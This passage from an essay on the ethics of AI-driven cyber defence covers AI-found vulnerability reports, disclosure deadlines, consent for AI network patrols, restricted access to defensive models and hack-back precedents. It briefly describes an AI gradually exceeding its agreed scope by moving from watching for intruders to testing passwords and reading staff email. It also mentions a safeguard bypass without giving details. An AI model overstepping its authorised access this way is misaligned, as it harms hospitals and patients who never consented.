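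Something close to the sticker version happened in Mexico, where Ford agreed to put LoJack into certain new models in certain states and its dealers advertised which ones. From 2002 the programme spread to 13 models. Thefts of the protected cars fell by about 55%. Gonzalez-Navarro found no significant change for unprotected cars in the same states or for cars in distant states, but thefts rose in neighbouring states, especially of the same models sold there without LoJack. In his 2008 working paper, he wrote that these additional thefts replaced most of those LoJack had prevented. The journal version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), supports a much smaller figure, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

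Attackers can often see whether a server is up to date, much as a thief can see an alarm sticker. They scan the internet for machines running outdated programs, so a patched machine drops off their list while a clinic's unpatched one stays on it. An AI agent that watches for intruders inside a hospital's network is more like LoJack, the hidden car tracker, because attackers cannot easily tell from outside which hospitals have one. A security company that wanted to avoid diverting attacks to others could therefore put more effort into detection and advertise its customers' names less.

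The evidence from cybercrime is rougher, since defences are rarely introduced state by state and many victims keep quiet. When banks put chips into payment cards, the cards became much harder to copy, and fraudsters turned to buying things online with stolen card numbers. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chips cannot explain all of the rise in online fraud. Ransomware gangs responded similarly to better backups. From about 2019, many began copying victims' files before locking them, so that they could threaten to publish the files even if the victim restored everything. Good backups may now keep a hospital running without preventing criminals from publishing its patients' records.

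How readily an attacker moves on to another target also depends on who the attacker is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) distinguishes states, criminals, terrorists, political hackers, thrill seekers and insiders. A gang that wants a ransom can get it from almost any hospital, but a spy who wants one patient's records gains nothing by attacking a different hospital. Lohn notes that smaller organisations cannot afford large security teams, so criminals turned away from other targets are likely to attack them instead. He collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI will help.

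An essay on the blog The Course Correct criticises the hope that more defensive technology will make everyone safer. It measures each conflict by the attacker's costs relative to the defender's. In its example, the imaginary Countryland spends billions on walls against its neighbours, which makes one of them, Nationplace, much less likely to invade. Another neighbour, Stateground, has biological weapons that it never dared to use because the disease would have spread back across the border. The walls now keep the disease inside Countryland, so Stateground could use the weapons with less risk to itself. In the essay's figures, the balance between Countryland and Nationplace moves from 1:2, which favours attack, to 3:1, which favours defence, while the balance with Stateground might fall to 1:50. The geometric mean of the two final figures is about 1:4, so by that measure the walls have made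 the whole system more dangerous. There are other ways to combine the figures, and the example was designed to have a bad outcome, but it shows why defenders should consider what each attacker would do instead.

None of this gives the clinic a right to have the company leave its servers unpatched, just as the man across the street had no right to the woman's weak lock. Patching also denies attackers a machine they could use to attack the clinic. Act A would be different if the company set up its network to pass attackers on to the clinic's, because it would then be using the clinic as a shield.

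### From discovery to an installed patch

Act B has consequences once the AI finds a flaw. Suppose it discovers that a program hospitals use to open medical images will run hidden commands if someone sends it a specially made file. Security researchers usually tell the maintainers privately and publish later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Each step creates work for someone and leaves someone at risk.

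| Step | Who does the work | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The company's AI and whoever checks its results | All users, who do not know about the flaw |
| Private report | The company writes it; the maintainers reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is | All users, and more so if the report leaks |
| Deadline | The maintainers, who must find the time | All users, if the time runs out |
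| Patch | The maintainers, who write, test and release it | Users who have not installed it |
| Publication | The company, the maintainers or both | Users who have no patch or have not installed it |
| Installation | Users and their technical staff | Whoever is late |

Releasing a patch can increase the danger to people who haven't installed it yet. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and work out how to attack anyone still using the old one. A web browser may update itself overnight, but the software in a hospital scanner may have to wait months for its manufacturer to test the change, and patients have no say in when the patch is released or installed.

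AI has made it much easier to find possible flaws in other people's software, but the maintainers still have to decide whether a report is true, whether the flaw matters, and whether a repair would break something else. Each discovery gives the company that made it a safer product and perhaps some publicity, but adds to the maintainers' work.

### The maintainers' complaint

In late 2025 this became a public dispute between Google and FFmpeg, an open-source project, maintained largely by volunteers, whose code plays and converts video in many products. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from a 1995 LucasArts game. The volunteers fixed it, then complained on social media, calling such reports "CVE slop" after the public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities. They objected that one of the world's richest companies, which itself relies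 on FFmpeg, was paying for AI to find obscure flaws and leaving volunteers to fix them against a deadline. They wanted Google to send patches with its reports, or money.

Google's defenders answered that the format's age and the game's few remaining players did not matter, because an attacker needs only to send a file in that format to a program that will try to open it. The flaw also existed before Google reported it. Both sides had a point, since users were better off with the flaw repaired and Google could have done more of the work.

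Maintainers lose more time when the reports are false. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a small project whose data-transfer tool runs on billions of devices. In 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of the security reports curl received were worthless AI-written text, and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a team of seven, sometimes for hours. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones. Stenberg did not object to AI itself. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent him a list of problems found by AI tools, which led to about 50 corrections.

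Another maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, looked after libxml2, a widely used program for reading structured documents, largely in his spare time. In June 2025 he announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug and no longer keep them secret until a deadline. He later gave up maintaining it. If companies send volunteers more reports than they can handle, the volunteers may quit and leave nobody to receive the reports.

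### The finders' reply, and the deadlines they set

Finders say that if they do not report a flaw, an attacker will find it and keep quiet. Whether they are right depends on how often two people find the same flaw. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 secret vulnerabilities and estimated that others discover around 6% of such flaws within a year. At that rate, a finder who published an unpatched flaw would usually alert attackers to a flaw they did not know about.

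The rate is probably higher now, because thousands of people can point similar models at the same code. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at finding vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. A higher rate makes it more urgent to tell maintainers about a flaw, but does not by itself justify publishing the flaw before they have fixed it.

In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could find software flaws much faster than people could deal with them. It found 271 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which has paid engineers and can update its users' browsers automatically, fixed them. But when Anthropic announced the model that April, it said that over 99% of all the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched. Many had been reported only recently or not at all, so the figure does not mean that maintainers had ignored them. Anthropic at first restricted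 the model to selected organisations, so most volunteer maintainers could not use it to check their own code.

AI companies set different terms for the software maintainers who receive their reports. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they fix it in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. In July 2025 the team began naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Google said Big Sleep would try the same practice.

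Anthropic's 2026 policy for flaws found by Claude also starts from a 90-day disclosure deadline, and normally allows about 45 days after a patch before technical details are published. Anthropic commits to having a person check each report and to agreeing on a manageable pace with maintainers who receive many. OpenAI's June 2025 policy sets no fixed deadline by default, which helps a volunteer who needs another month but also a large software firm that would rather not fix the flaw.

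Google has also begun using AI to help meet the demand for patches. In October 2025 it said that CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs vulnerabilities, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects over six months. Maintainers must still review AI-written patches, but they no longer have to write the fixes from scratch.

### When a deadline becomes pressure

Under Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings, the hospital company is warning the maintainers if it would publish a flaw after 90 days whatever they did, because users need to know, and threatening them if it sets the date to make them work faster. Most deadlines do both. Project Zero uses them partly because software firms used to leave reported flaws unfixed for months, and it wanted to make that embarrassing.

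The deadline is seldom coercive by Wertheimer's test, because maintainers have no right to stop others from discussing public code. But it can still be unfair. A firm that sells a product has taken its customers' money and can hire more engineers, whereas a volunteer has usually given the code away under a licence that promises nothing, and a company using it for free has no claim on the volunteer's time.

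The number of reports matters as much as the date. Suppose the hospital company's AI finds 200 flaws in a project run by two volunteers, who each have five hours a week for it. If checking and repairing a flaw takes three hours, the whole list takes 600 hours. In 90 days, or about 13 weeks, the volunteers have 130 hours, enough for 43 flaws. If the company sends all 200 reports on the same day and publishes on schedule, it will tell attackers about 157 unfixed flaws, even though each report might have been reasonable alone.

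A judge could therefore look at how the company decided what to send and when. A company that is hardening its software checks each flaw before reporting it, sends the dangerous ones first and asks how many reports the maintainers can handle. It offers a tested patch or pays somebody to write one. If the maintainers reply and make progress, it gives them more time, unless attackers have already started using the flaw. A company that sends its AI's unchecked output, advertises how many reports it has sent and refuses to help has shifted part of its own security work onto volunteers.

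The company may repair its own copy of the software at once, since its hospitals should not have to wait for everyone else. Other users lose nothing by this if it tells the maintainers the same day. If it keeps the flaw secret so that it can sell hospitals protection that its competitors lack, it leaves everyone else exposed for its own profit. If it keeps the flaw secret because it might one day want a way into other people's computers, it is no longer doing defensive work.

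Sometimes nobody answers the report because the maintainer has died, changed jobs or lost interest. A 90-day deadline then puts pressure on no one, and publishing the details mainly helps attackers. The company would do more good by releasing a repaired version that others can adopt, and by warning the organisations it knows are using the old one before it publishes the details.

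## Defending partners who agree, and what their consent covers

The hospital company patrols its members' networks under contract (act C), so its members, unlike the stranger with the hacked router, have agreed to what it does. But their agreement excuses the company only if it covers a stated range of acts and came from someone who had the authority to give it, knew what the AI might do, had a real option to refuse, and can withdraw it. Similarly, under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, one state's consent excuses another's act only as far as the act stays within the limits of that consent.

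### Who can agree, and for whom

A hospital's director can consent on the hospital's behalf, but many of the machines on its network may belong to others. The manufacturer may lease out the scanner, a separate firm may run the blood laboratory, and a visiting surgeon may bring her own laptop. A company defending the hospital needs those owners' agreement before its AI logs in to their machines. The AI can't tell who owns a machine from its network address, so a person has to give it a list of the machines it may touch. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets the terms for using Anthropic's models with fewer restrictions on security work, asks in-house teams that stage mock attacks to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance.

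The patients have signed nothing with the company, and its AI may come across their records while it looks for malware. Asking them all would be impractical, and some are unconscious. American health privacy rules let a hospital share records without asking each patient if a contractor needs them for the hospital's own work and a contract limits what the contractor does with the records.

A hospital may hire a company to do what the hospital could properly do itself. Its own technicians could have scanned the file server for malware, so the contract can stand in for the patients' agreement to a scan. The contract can't replace their agreement to let the company train its commercial AI on identifiable records, because the hospital never had that permission to pass on. A director who gives up the records in return for a discount is helping the company impose on the patients, not consenting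 on their behalf.

### What the hospital has agreed to

A contract for "network security services" could cover almost anything. A better one would let the AI read traffic logs, scan files on listed machines and disconnect an office computer immediately, but require it to ask the senior nurse before disconnecting anything attached to a patient. An AI tends to exceed its agreed scope gradually. It starts by watching for intruders, then tests staff passwords, then reads staff email to look for fraudulent messages. Each step is useful and close to the one before, but the director agreed only to the first.

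A partner who consents for her hospital need not understand how the model works, but she has to know what it can do to the hospital. If she thinks she has bought only an alarm, but the AI can also shut down a ward's medicine cabinet, she has not agreed to the shutdown. The company cannot list everything an agent might do, but it can tell her what the agent is unable to do because it has no password for the machines, which is a firmer promise than a prediction of the agent's behaviour.

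She should also know who else will see the data. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users of Mythos models must by default let Anthropic keep the data for 30 days for safety monitoring. If the hospital company runs its patrols on Mythos, Anthropic, a firm the director has never dealt with, could hold fragments of patients' records.

Whether a partner can really refuse depends on what else is available. If an insurer will cover only hospitals with competent protection, the director can still choose among suppliers, but if it will cover only this company's customers, her signature is much weaker evidence of what she wants. A hospital may also be free to cancel on 30 days' notice but unable to leave in practice because nobody there remembers how to run the network. It can find out whether it could leave by running the network without the AI for one weekend a year.

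### Requests and invitations between states

A state that wants help on its own networks can invite another state in. For the helper to use force against the attacker as collective self-defence, there must be an armed attack and the attacked state must ask for help. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States defended its military operations against Nicaragua as collective self-defence of El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The International Court of Justice held that the attacked state must also itself declare that it is the victim of an armed attack. El Salvador had made its declaration and request only in 1984, well after the American operations began, and this was one of the court's reasons for rejecting the defence.

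An AI that detects an attack on an ally may be ready to respond while the ally's ministers are asleep. The two governments could agree on some responses beforehand, but the agreement would have to be specific. A standing request to "respond to attacks on us" would leave the helper to decide what counts as an attack, and the court gave that decision to the victim.

The court also accepted that a government may invite foreign help but held that its opponents may not, since otherwise any state could intervene in another by finding a faction to invite it. It is not always clear who the government is. In March 2014 Russia produced a letter from Viktor Yanukovych asking it to send troops to Ukraine. By then he had fled Kyiv and parliament had voted to remove him. The leader of Crimea's regional government had also asked Russia for help. Few other governments accepted either invitation as valid.

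An invitation also has limits and can end. Congo had let Ugandan troops act against rebels near the two countries' border. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice found that this permission covered only that region and purpose, so it did not excuse Uganda's operations deeper inside the country. The court also found that Congo had withdrawn its permission by early August 1998 and that doing so required no particular formality.

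### Hunt forward missions

US Cyber Command, which conducts the US military's operations in computer networks, regularly works on other countries' networks by invitation. In these "hunt forward" missions, its teams look for intruders alongside the host's staff and learn about tools that the same hackers may use against the United States. According to MeriTalk (2024), the command sent out about five teams in 2018 and 22 in 2023, and its hosts have included Lithuania, Albania, Canada and Zambia. By late 2023, SecurityWeek reports, it had carried out 55 operations on more than 75 networks. Rudd (2026), the head of the command, reported more than a hundred deployments to over 30 countries in his Senate testimony, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, with more than two dozen missions in 2025.

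The teams search government and military networks and share the results with the host, the rest of the American military, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and private industry, according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America*. Cyber Command also publishes some of the malware the teams find. An earlier commander, General Haugh, told Congress that the missions had led to the release of more than 90 samples, which help people in countries that never hosted a team.

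A government can clearly admit visitors to its own ministries' networks, but it would need the owner's agreement, or a power under its own law, to let them into a private hospital's. It is harder to judge how much the hosts know. The teams' commander, Rudd, also directs the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications. That is not evidence that the teams abuse the invitation, but a careful host would want a written list of what they may copy and keep. SecurityWeek remarks that little information about the missions has become public. Outsiders can see that hosts receive findings, but not whether the Americans told them beforehand who else would receive them.

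### Who gets the strongest defensive models

Companies that build AI models also choose whom to help. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company first gave access in April 2026 to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

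In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. About 200 organisations had been given a place, but Anthropic admitted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools like these.

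Ten days later, even those lost access to the newest models. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official confirming that the order came from the Commerce Department. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, which it understood to be a method of getting round Fable's safeguards. When the government later relented, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

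A Canadian hospital whose defences ran on Mythos 5 would have lost them that evening, even though neither the hospital nor its supplier wanted to end their agreement. Anthropic's other models kept working. A partner that relies on a foreign model therefore needs a second model ready to take over if someone outside the agreement ends it.

By October Anthropic had replaced hand-picked membership with applications. Its Cyber Verification Program has three tiers:

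| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows | Users and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | No default limit on users; decision in about two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 users; about two weeks, often longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Authorised mock attacks on critical infrastructure | Up to 25 users; no target, and the US government takes part in the review |

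Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier. Anthropic forbids some acts in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and may narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies.

The hospital company would need a separate approval to defend its members, since ordinary approval covers only an applicant's own systems. One route is a "managed service", in which customers receive only finished work that the supplier's staff have reviewed. An agent that patrols all night and acts on its own would hardly fit. The other route is a product whose users cannot direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described building Mythos into security firms' products this way, so that people defending hospitals would receive an alert or a patch but could not ask the model for an exploit.

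OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In February it opened a pilot programme, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and it later gave the customers it had checked most thoroughly GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests. In August it set up two tiers, described in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber for testing exploits and more advanced research.

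When deciding whether to approve an applicant, OpenAI considers who they are, what the risks are, what they want to do and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Its earlier Trusted Access terms were narrower than Anthropic's current terms because they limited use to approved internal work and ruled out serving customers. Under those terms, the hospital company could have protected its own servers but none of its hospitals.

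### Whether choosing some imposes on the rest

Refusing to share a tool does not by itself coerce anyone, and much of what the chosen organisations do helps the others. If Microsoft uses Mythos to repair Windows, a clinic that Anthropic has never heard of gets the update. That is a good reason to start with widely used software. But it does little for a firm that makes appointment software for 300 clinics, because the firm is too small for Anthropic's list and its software is too obscure for anyone on the list to examine. Attackers may also turn to such firms as larger targets become harder to attack.

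The people left out have a stronger complaint if the company that excluded them also helped create the danger. Anthropic expected other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. It sees its programme as a head start for defenders. A critic could reply that each new model pushes rival companies to build the next. On that view, the clinic's situation should be compared with a world in which nobody had raced to build such models, and the clinic is worse off than it would have been there. Anthropic would say that others would have built them anyway. Neither side can prove what would have happened, but a company that profits from the race has at least some reason to help those it leaves out. Anthropic has taken steps in that direction by donating to open-source projects and later opening applications.

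Access restrictions also affect defenders who are not partners. Axios reports that ordinary AI models refused many defenders' security requests because the companies were trying to keep the same abilities from criminals. A hospital technician who needs to test a flaw may have to prove her identity and hand over her data for monitoring, or do without the model's help. These conditions are usually fair if she can meet them in time. Restrictions become a more serious imposition if a supplier uses its control over access to shut out competitors, or if a government shuts out defenders for being foreign.

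A foreign partner may also ask what else the supplier does with the model. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* mentions reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in offensive operations. A partner may not mind, but it should be able to consider this before connecting its networks.

### The entente: an offer or a threat?

In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then have military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, a share in AI's benefits for countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei hoped that more and more countries would accept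 the offer, until even the coalition's worst adversaries preferred to stop competing, take the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

Amodei returned to the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he no longer speaks of carrots and sticks and says that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend each other against hostile AI, and would have to reject AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, then other countries willing to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world. But he still wants to make staying out "less and less attractive" and its costs "clear".

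If a country that has no AI industry and buys few advanced chips declines the proposal, it goes without the coalition's new medicines and cyberdefences, which it never had. For that country, the proposal is an offer, like the travel agent's. Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

A country might have built data centres and expect to go on buying chips for them when the coalition tells it that shipments will stop unless it joins. Refusing would leave the country worse off than it had reason to expect, so the proposal is a threat by Nozick's baseline. The coalition also resembles Zimmerman's employer on the island, since it would control most of the supply and help to block other routes. The country may still have no legal complaint, because the court in *Nicaragua* did not regard even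 a trade embargo as unlawful intervention.

Amodei's wording leaves it unclear which of these positions a neutral country would be in. He writes of denying the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition, and a few lines later to "adversaries". A neutral country is outside the coalition but is not its adversary. If it can still buy chips after declining to join, the proposal is an offer. For China, which Amodei names as a target of export controls, the proposal is much closer to a threat, and the remaining dispute is over whether the threat is justified.

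Amodei's best defence is that the old baseline is disappearing whatever the democracies do. He compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. If an autocracy would otherwise gain that advantage first, a neutral country might be better off under the coalition's terms, even harsh ones, than under the autocracy's. This argument depends on a forecast about who would win without the coalition, and on trusting the coalition's leading members. Current Affairs attacks that trust, arguing that Amodei is handing a terrible power to the American military, and calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic.

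The physicist Max Tegmark doubts that the coalition could deliver what it promises its members. In *The Hopium Wars* he reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that if the United States and China race to build artificial general intelligence, only the machines will win. If he is right, members would be relying for protection on a system that their protectors could not control, and their consent would hardly be informed unless the coalition told them so.

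Amodei does not say what would happen to a member that left. A country whose hospitals and army had come to depend on the coalition's AI might find it hard to leave. The coalition could make its proposal more like an offer by setting the terms for leaving in advance. For instance, it could let a former member keep the chips it had bought and run the defensive systems for two more years while it found replacements.

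## Entering computers whose owners have not agreed

In act D, a stranger's hijacked router is attacking a member hospital, so the company's AI enters the router and deletes the malware. The stranger has signed no contract and probably doesn't know that anything is wrong. This is a mild form of hack-back, which means responding to an attack by entering or damaging the systems it seems to come from. According to Lawfare, hack-back typically involves acting on someone else's network. American law has long barred private companies from doing it, but Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) reports that in August President Trump told his government to let selected firms hack back on its behalf.

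The company could instead have blocked the router's traffic, asked a court for the domain name the criminals use to control the router, or gone further and disabled the criminals' server. Companies, police forces and armies have done all of these things, and the more they interfered with other people's property, the more a mistake could harm a bystander.

### Blocking traffic

A hospital that refuses the router's traffic acts only on its own network, but it may shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Mobile phone companies often put thousands of customers behind one internet address, so blocking that address because of one infected phone may also turn away patients trying to book appointments online. A block that expires after an hour limits the damage, and patients can still telephone.

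A block reaches further when an internet carrier imposes it. In 2015 the carrier Level 3 and the equipment maker Cisco were watching a group that broke into servers by guessing passwords. At times the group produced over a third of all internet traffic using SSH, the usual way to log in to a server remotely. That April, Level 3 stopped carrying traffic for the group's addresses, without a court order. Its customers could no longer reach those addresses, but would have had little reason to. But if a carrier mistook an ordinary hosting firm for the group, it would cut off everyone whose website the firm hosts.

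### Seizing domain names

Malware often finds its controllers by looking up a domain name. If a court transfers the name to someone else, the infected machines contact the new holder and the criminals lose control of them. Nobody has to enter a victim's computer, but honest people may also depend on the same name.

No-IP is a small American firm that lets people reach a home computer or camera under a fixed name even though its internet address keeps changing. In 2014, Microsoft told a federal court in Nevada that criminals were using about 18,000 No-IP names to control two families of malware, which its products had detected 7.4 million times in a year. At the end of June, the court gave Microsoft control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains without first hearing from No-IP.

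Microsoft meant to block only the malicious names, but its system failed to let the others through. No-IP said that about 4 million names and 1.8 million customers were cut off, and complained that Microsoft had never asked it to remove the criminals. On these figures, fewer than one name in 200 was malicious. Microsoft gave the domains back within days. In the settlement that July, it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals and blamed a technical error for the outages. A court had given Microsoft permission, but a judge who hears only one side can't easily find out how many bystanders share a domain.

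The FBI chose a narrower target in October 2026, when it seized seven domains that Chinese state-linked hackers had used. According to *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026), a federal magistrate in Pennsylvania approved the warrant, and the domains now lead to FBI servers. Five of them had delivered malware, and the Justice Department confirmed about 20 Taiwanese universities as victims. If the hackers were the only ones using the domains, the seizure took nothing from anyone else.

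Zhang's account also gives a reason not to expect too much from a takedown. In September 2024 the FBI dismantled a network of more than 200,000 infected routers, cameras and other devices linked to the same Chinese contractor, Integrity Technology Group. Investigators still found a server for one of the contractor's hacking tools in March 2026 and a login page for another in September 2026.

### Deleting malware from victims' machines

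The closest official precedents for Act D are three clean-ups that changed computers without their owners' agreement. The numbers come from the US Justice Department.

| Clean-up | Computers | Who allowed it | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shells on Microsoft Exchange email servers, April 2021 | Hundreds cleaned, all in the United States | A federal court in Texas | The flaw the hackers had used, and any other malware |
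| Emotet, January to April 2021 | More than 1.6 million infected worldwide in the preceding months | Police and judicial authorities in eight countries | Other malware that Emotet had installed |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | 4,258 cleaned, all in the United States | A federal court in Pennsylvania, through nine warrants | Copies on USB drives and on computers that were offline |

A web shell is a small program that an intruder leaves on a server so that he can send it commands later. Hackers planted thousands of them on Exchange servers early in 2021. Microsoft released a patch in March and many owners removed the shells, but hundreds were still there in April. The FBI sent a command through each remaining shell to make the server delete only that file. It kept a copy of each as evidence and tried to tell the owners afterwards, by email or through their internet providers.

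Police removed Emotet through its own update system. Infected computers regularly fetched updates from the criminals' servers, so once the police controlled those servers, they replaced the update with a file of their own. The file cut the link to the criminals at once but did not remove Emotet until 25 April, which gave owners about three months to look for anything else Emotet had let in. The FBI removed PlugX with the malware's built-in command to delete itself, which it first tested to make sure that the command did not disturb the computers' normal work or collect their contents.

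All three clean-ups probably left the owners better off, but not permanently secure. An intruder can install a new web shell on a server that still has an unpatched flaw, and Emotet was spreading again by November 2021. The owners still had to do most of the work of securing their machines.

A French security firm, Sekoia, was in almost the same position as the hospital company. In 2023 it paid $7 to take over an internet address that one version of PlugX still contacted for orders. Over six months, about 2.5 million different addresses connected to the one it had taken over. Sekoia could have sent all the infected computers the command to delete the malware. It judged that a private firm should not make that decision for other people, so it offered national authorities the means to do it, leaving each to decide for its own country. French police accepted, and the FBI's clean-up followed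 from the same work.

The hospital company could take many of the FBI's precautions. It could test the deletion on the same model of router, remove one known file, leave itself no way back in, and write to the owner through his internet provider. But it would still lack a judge's permission. Since 2016 a federal rule has let one magistrate approve remote searches of hacked computers in many districts at once, if investigators make reasonable efforts to tell the owners. The FBI has to explain to that magistrate what it has found and what it will send, while the company would be acting only on its own opinion that the router is infected.

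Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* describes an FBI warning that attackers using one automated tool sometimes went from choosing an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. That speed is a good reason to let an AI cut off a hostile connection without waking anybody. But the company shouldn't use it as a reason to let the AI into the router without asking anyone, because the hospital can wait for the police and the router owner's internet provider once it has blocked the traffic.

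The plea is stronger if the router is also attacking people who can't protect themselves. But the company is then acting for the public, and no member hospital has the right to authorise that. The deletion could also break the router, which would cut off the owner's internet connection and perhaps disable the alarm that his elderly mother wears round her neck. On the facts given, Act D is therefore an unjustified imposition, even though it would probably do the owner some good.

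The FBI treats entry as a fallback. Its September 2026 cyber strategy, as summarised in Mondaq's *Declassified*, reserves court-authorised remote tools for cases where traditional investigation is insufficient. The Bureau also promises human review of its AI agents.

### Disabling the attacker's server

Police usually seize criminals' servers with help from the country where the servers are. In November 2025 Europol announced that Operation Endgame, a joint campaign against malware, had taken down or disrupted more than 1,025 servers. In February 2024 police from ten countries seized 34 servers from LockBit, a ransomware gang. LockBit opened a new site within a week, which suggests that destroying a gang's machines may not end its attacks.

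Armed forces sometimes break into computers remotely without the owners' consent. In November 2016 US Cyber Command broke into the Islamic State's media operation, deleted its files and locked its members out of their accounts. The group kept much of its material on commercial servers in countries outside the war. American officials argued about whether to warn those countries' governments, and the *Washington Post* reported that they eventually told about 15 of them.

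The hospital company would face the same problem with much less information. The server that controls the router may belong to a dentist in another country who doesn't know that criminals are using it. If the company wipes the server, the dentist loses his appointments and X-rays and the police lose evidence, while criminals with a backup are delayed by only an afternoon. If the attack is already over, wiping the server would mainly be punishment, which Denning and Strawser class as offence.

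### The American programme of August 2026

Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* describes the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a 2019 US bill that Congress never passed, which would have let victims of cyberattacks take limited measures outside their own networks. Its sponsors tried to protect the owners of hijacked computers by denying the bill's legal protection to anyone who did more on those computers than was needed to trace the attacker.

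President Trump has taken another route in the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which he signed on 12 August. Firms in the new programme would act for the federal government and under its control, and the memorandum does not make hack-back legal in general. Its wording closely follows an exception for authorised law enforcement work in the main American anti-hacking statute.

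Suppose the hospital company applied to join. It would first have to pass vetting of its staff, premises, skills and past performance, and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The departments may require it to keep at least $1 million in a bond or escrow account, which it would forfeit if it broke the contract. It could use threat information from its member hospitals to propose an operation. Two executive directors, one from each department, would have to review the proposal, and the company could not act until it had written approval and directions.

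The directors may approve two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, the company collects information by secretly entering a system without the owner's permission. In an effects operation, it may manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data.

**Permitted targets.** The target must be a foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans, their government or their interests. Groups are off limits if they belong to another state's own institutions or are "wholly operated" on its orders. Officials are to assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

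The two directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum does not state whether anyone above them could approve one.

A company that discovers it has gone beyond its approval must stop, limit the effects on anyone it has reached by mistake, and immediately inform the centre that runs the programme. The memorandum's three examples, none of which involves a foreigner, are mistakenly hitting an American, a computer in the United States, or a computer that an American controls.

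If the company's AI strays into a router in Ohio, the company must stop, but if the router is in Portugal, the company must stop only if its approved plan did not cover that router. The Portuguese owner has some indirect protection, because operations must respect America's international obligations and may target only criminal groups. But governments disagree about whether entering his router would breach Portugal's sovereignty, and the framework for choosing targets must follow a classified annex. The memorandum also doesn't provide for compensating him if the router breaks. The company's forfeited bond would be a penalty for breaking its contract with the US government, to which he is not a party.

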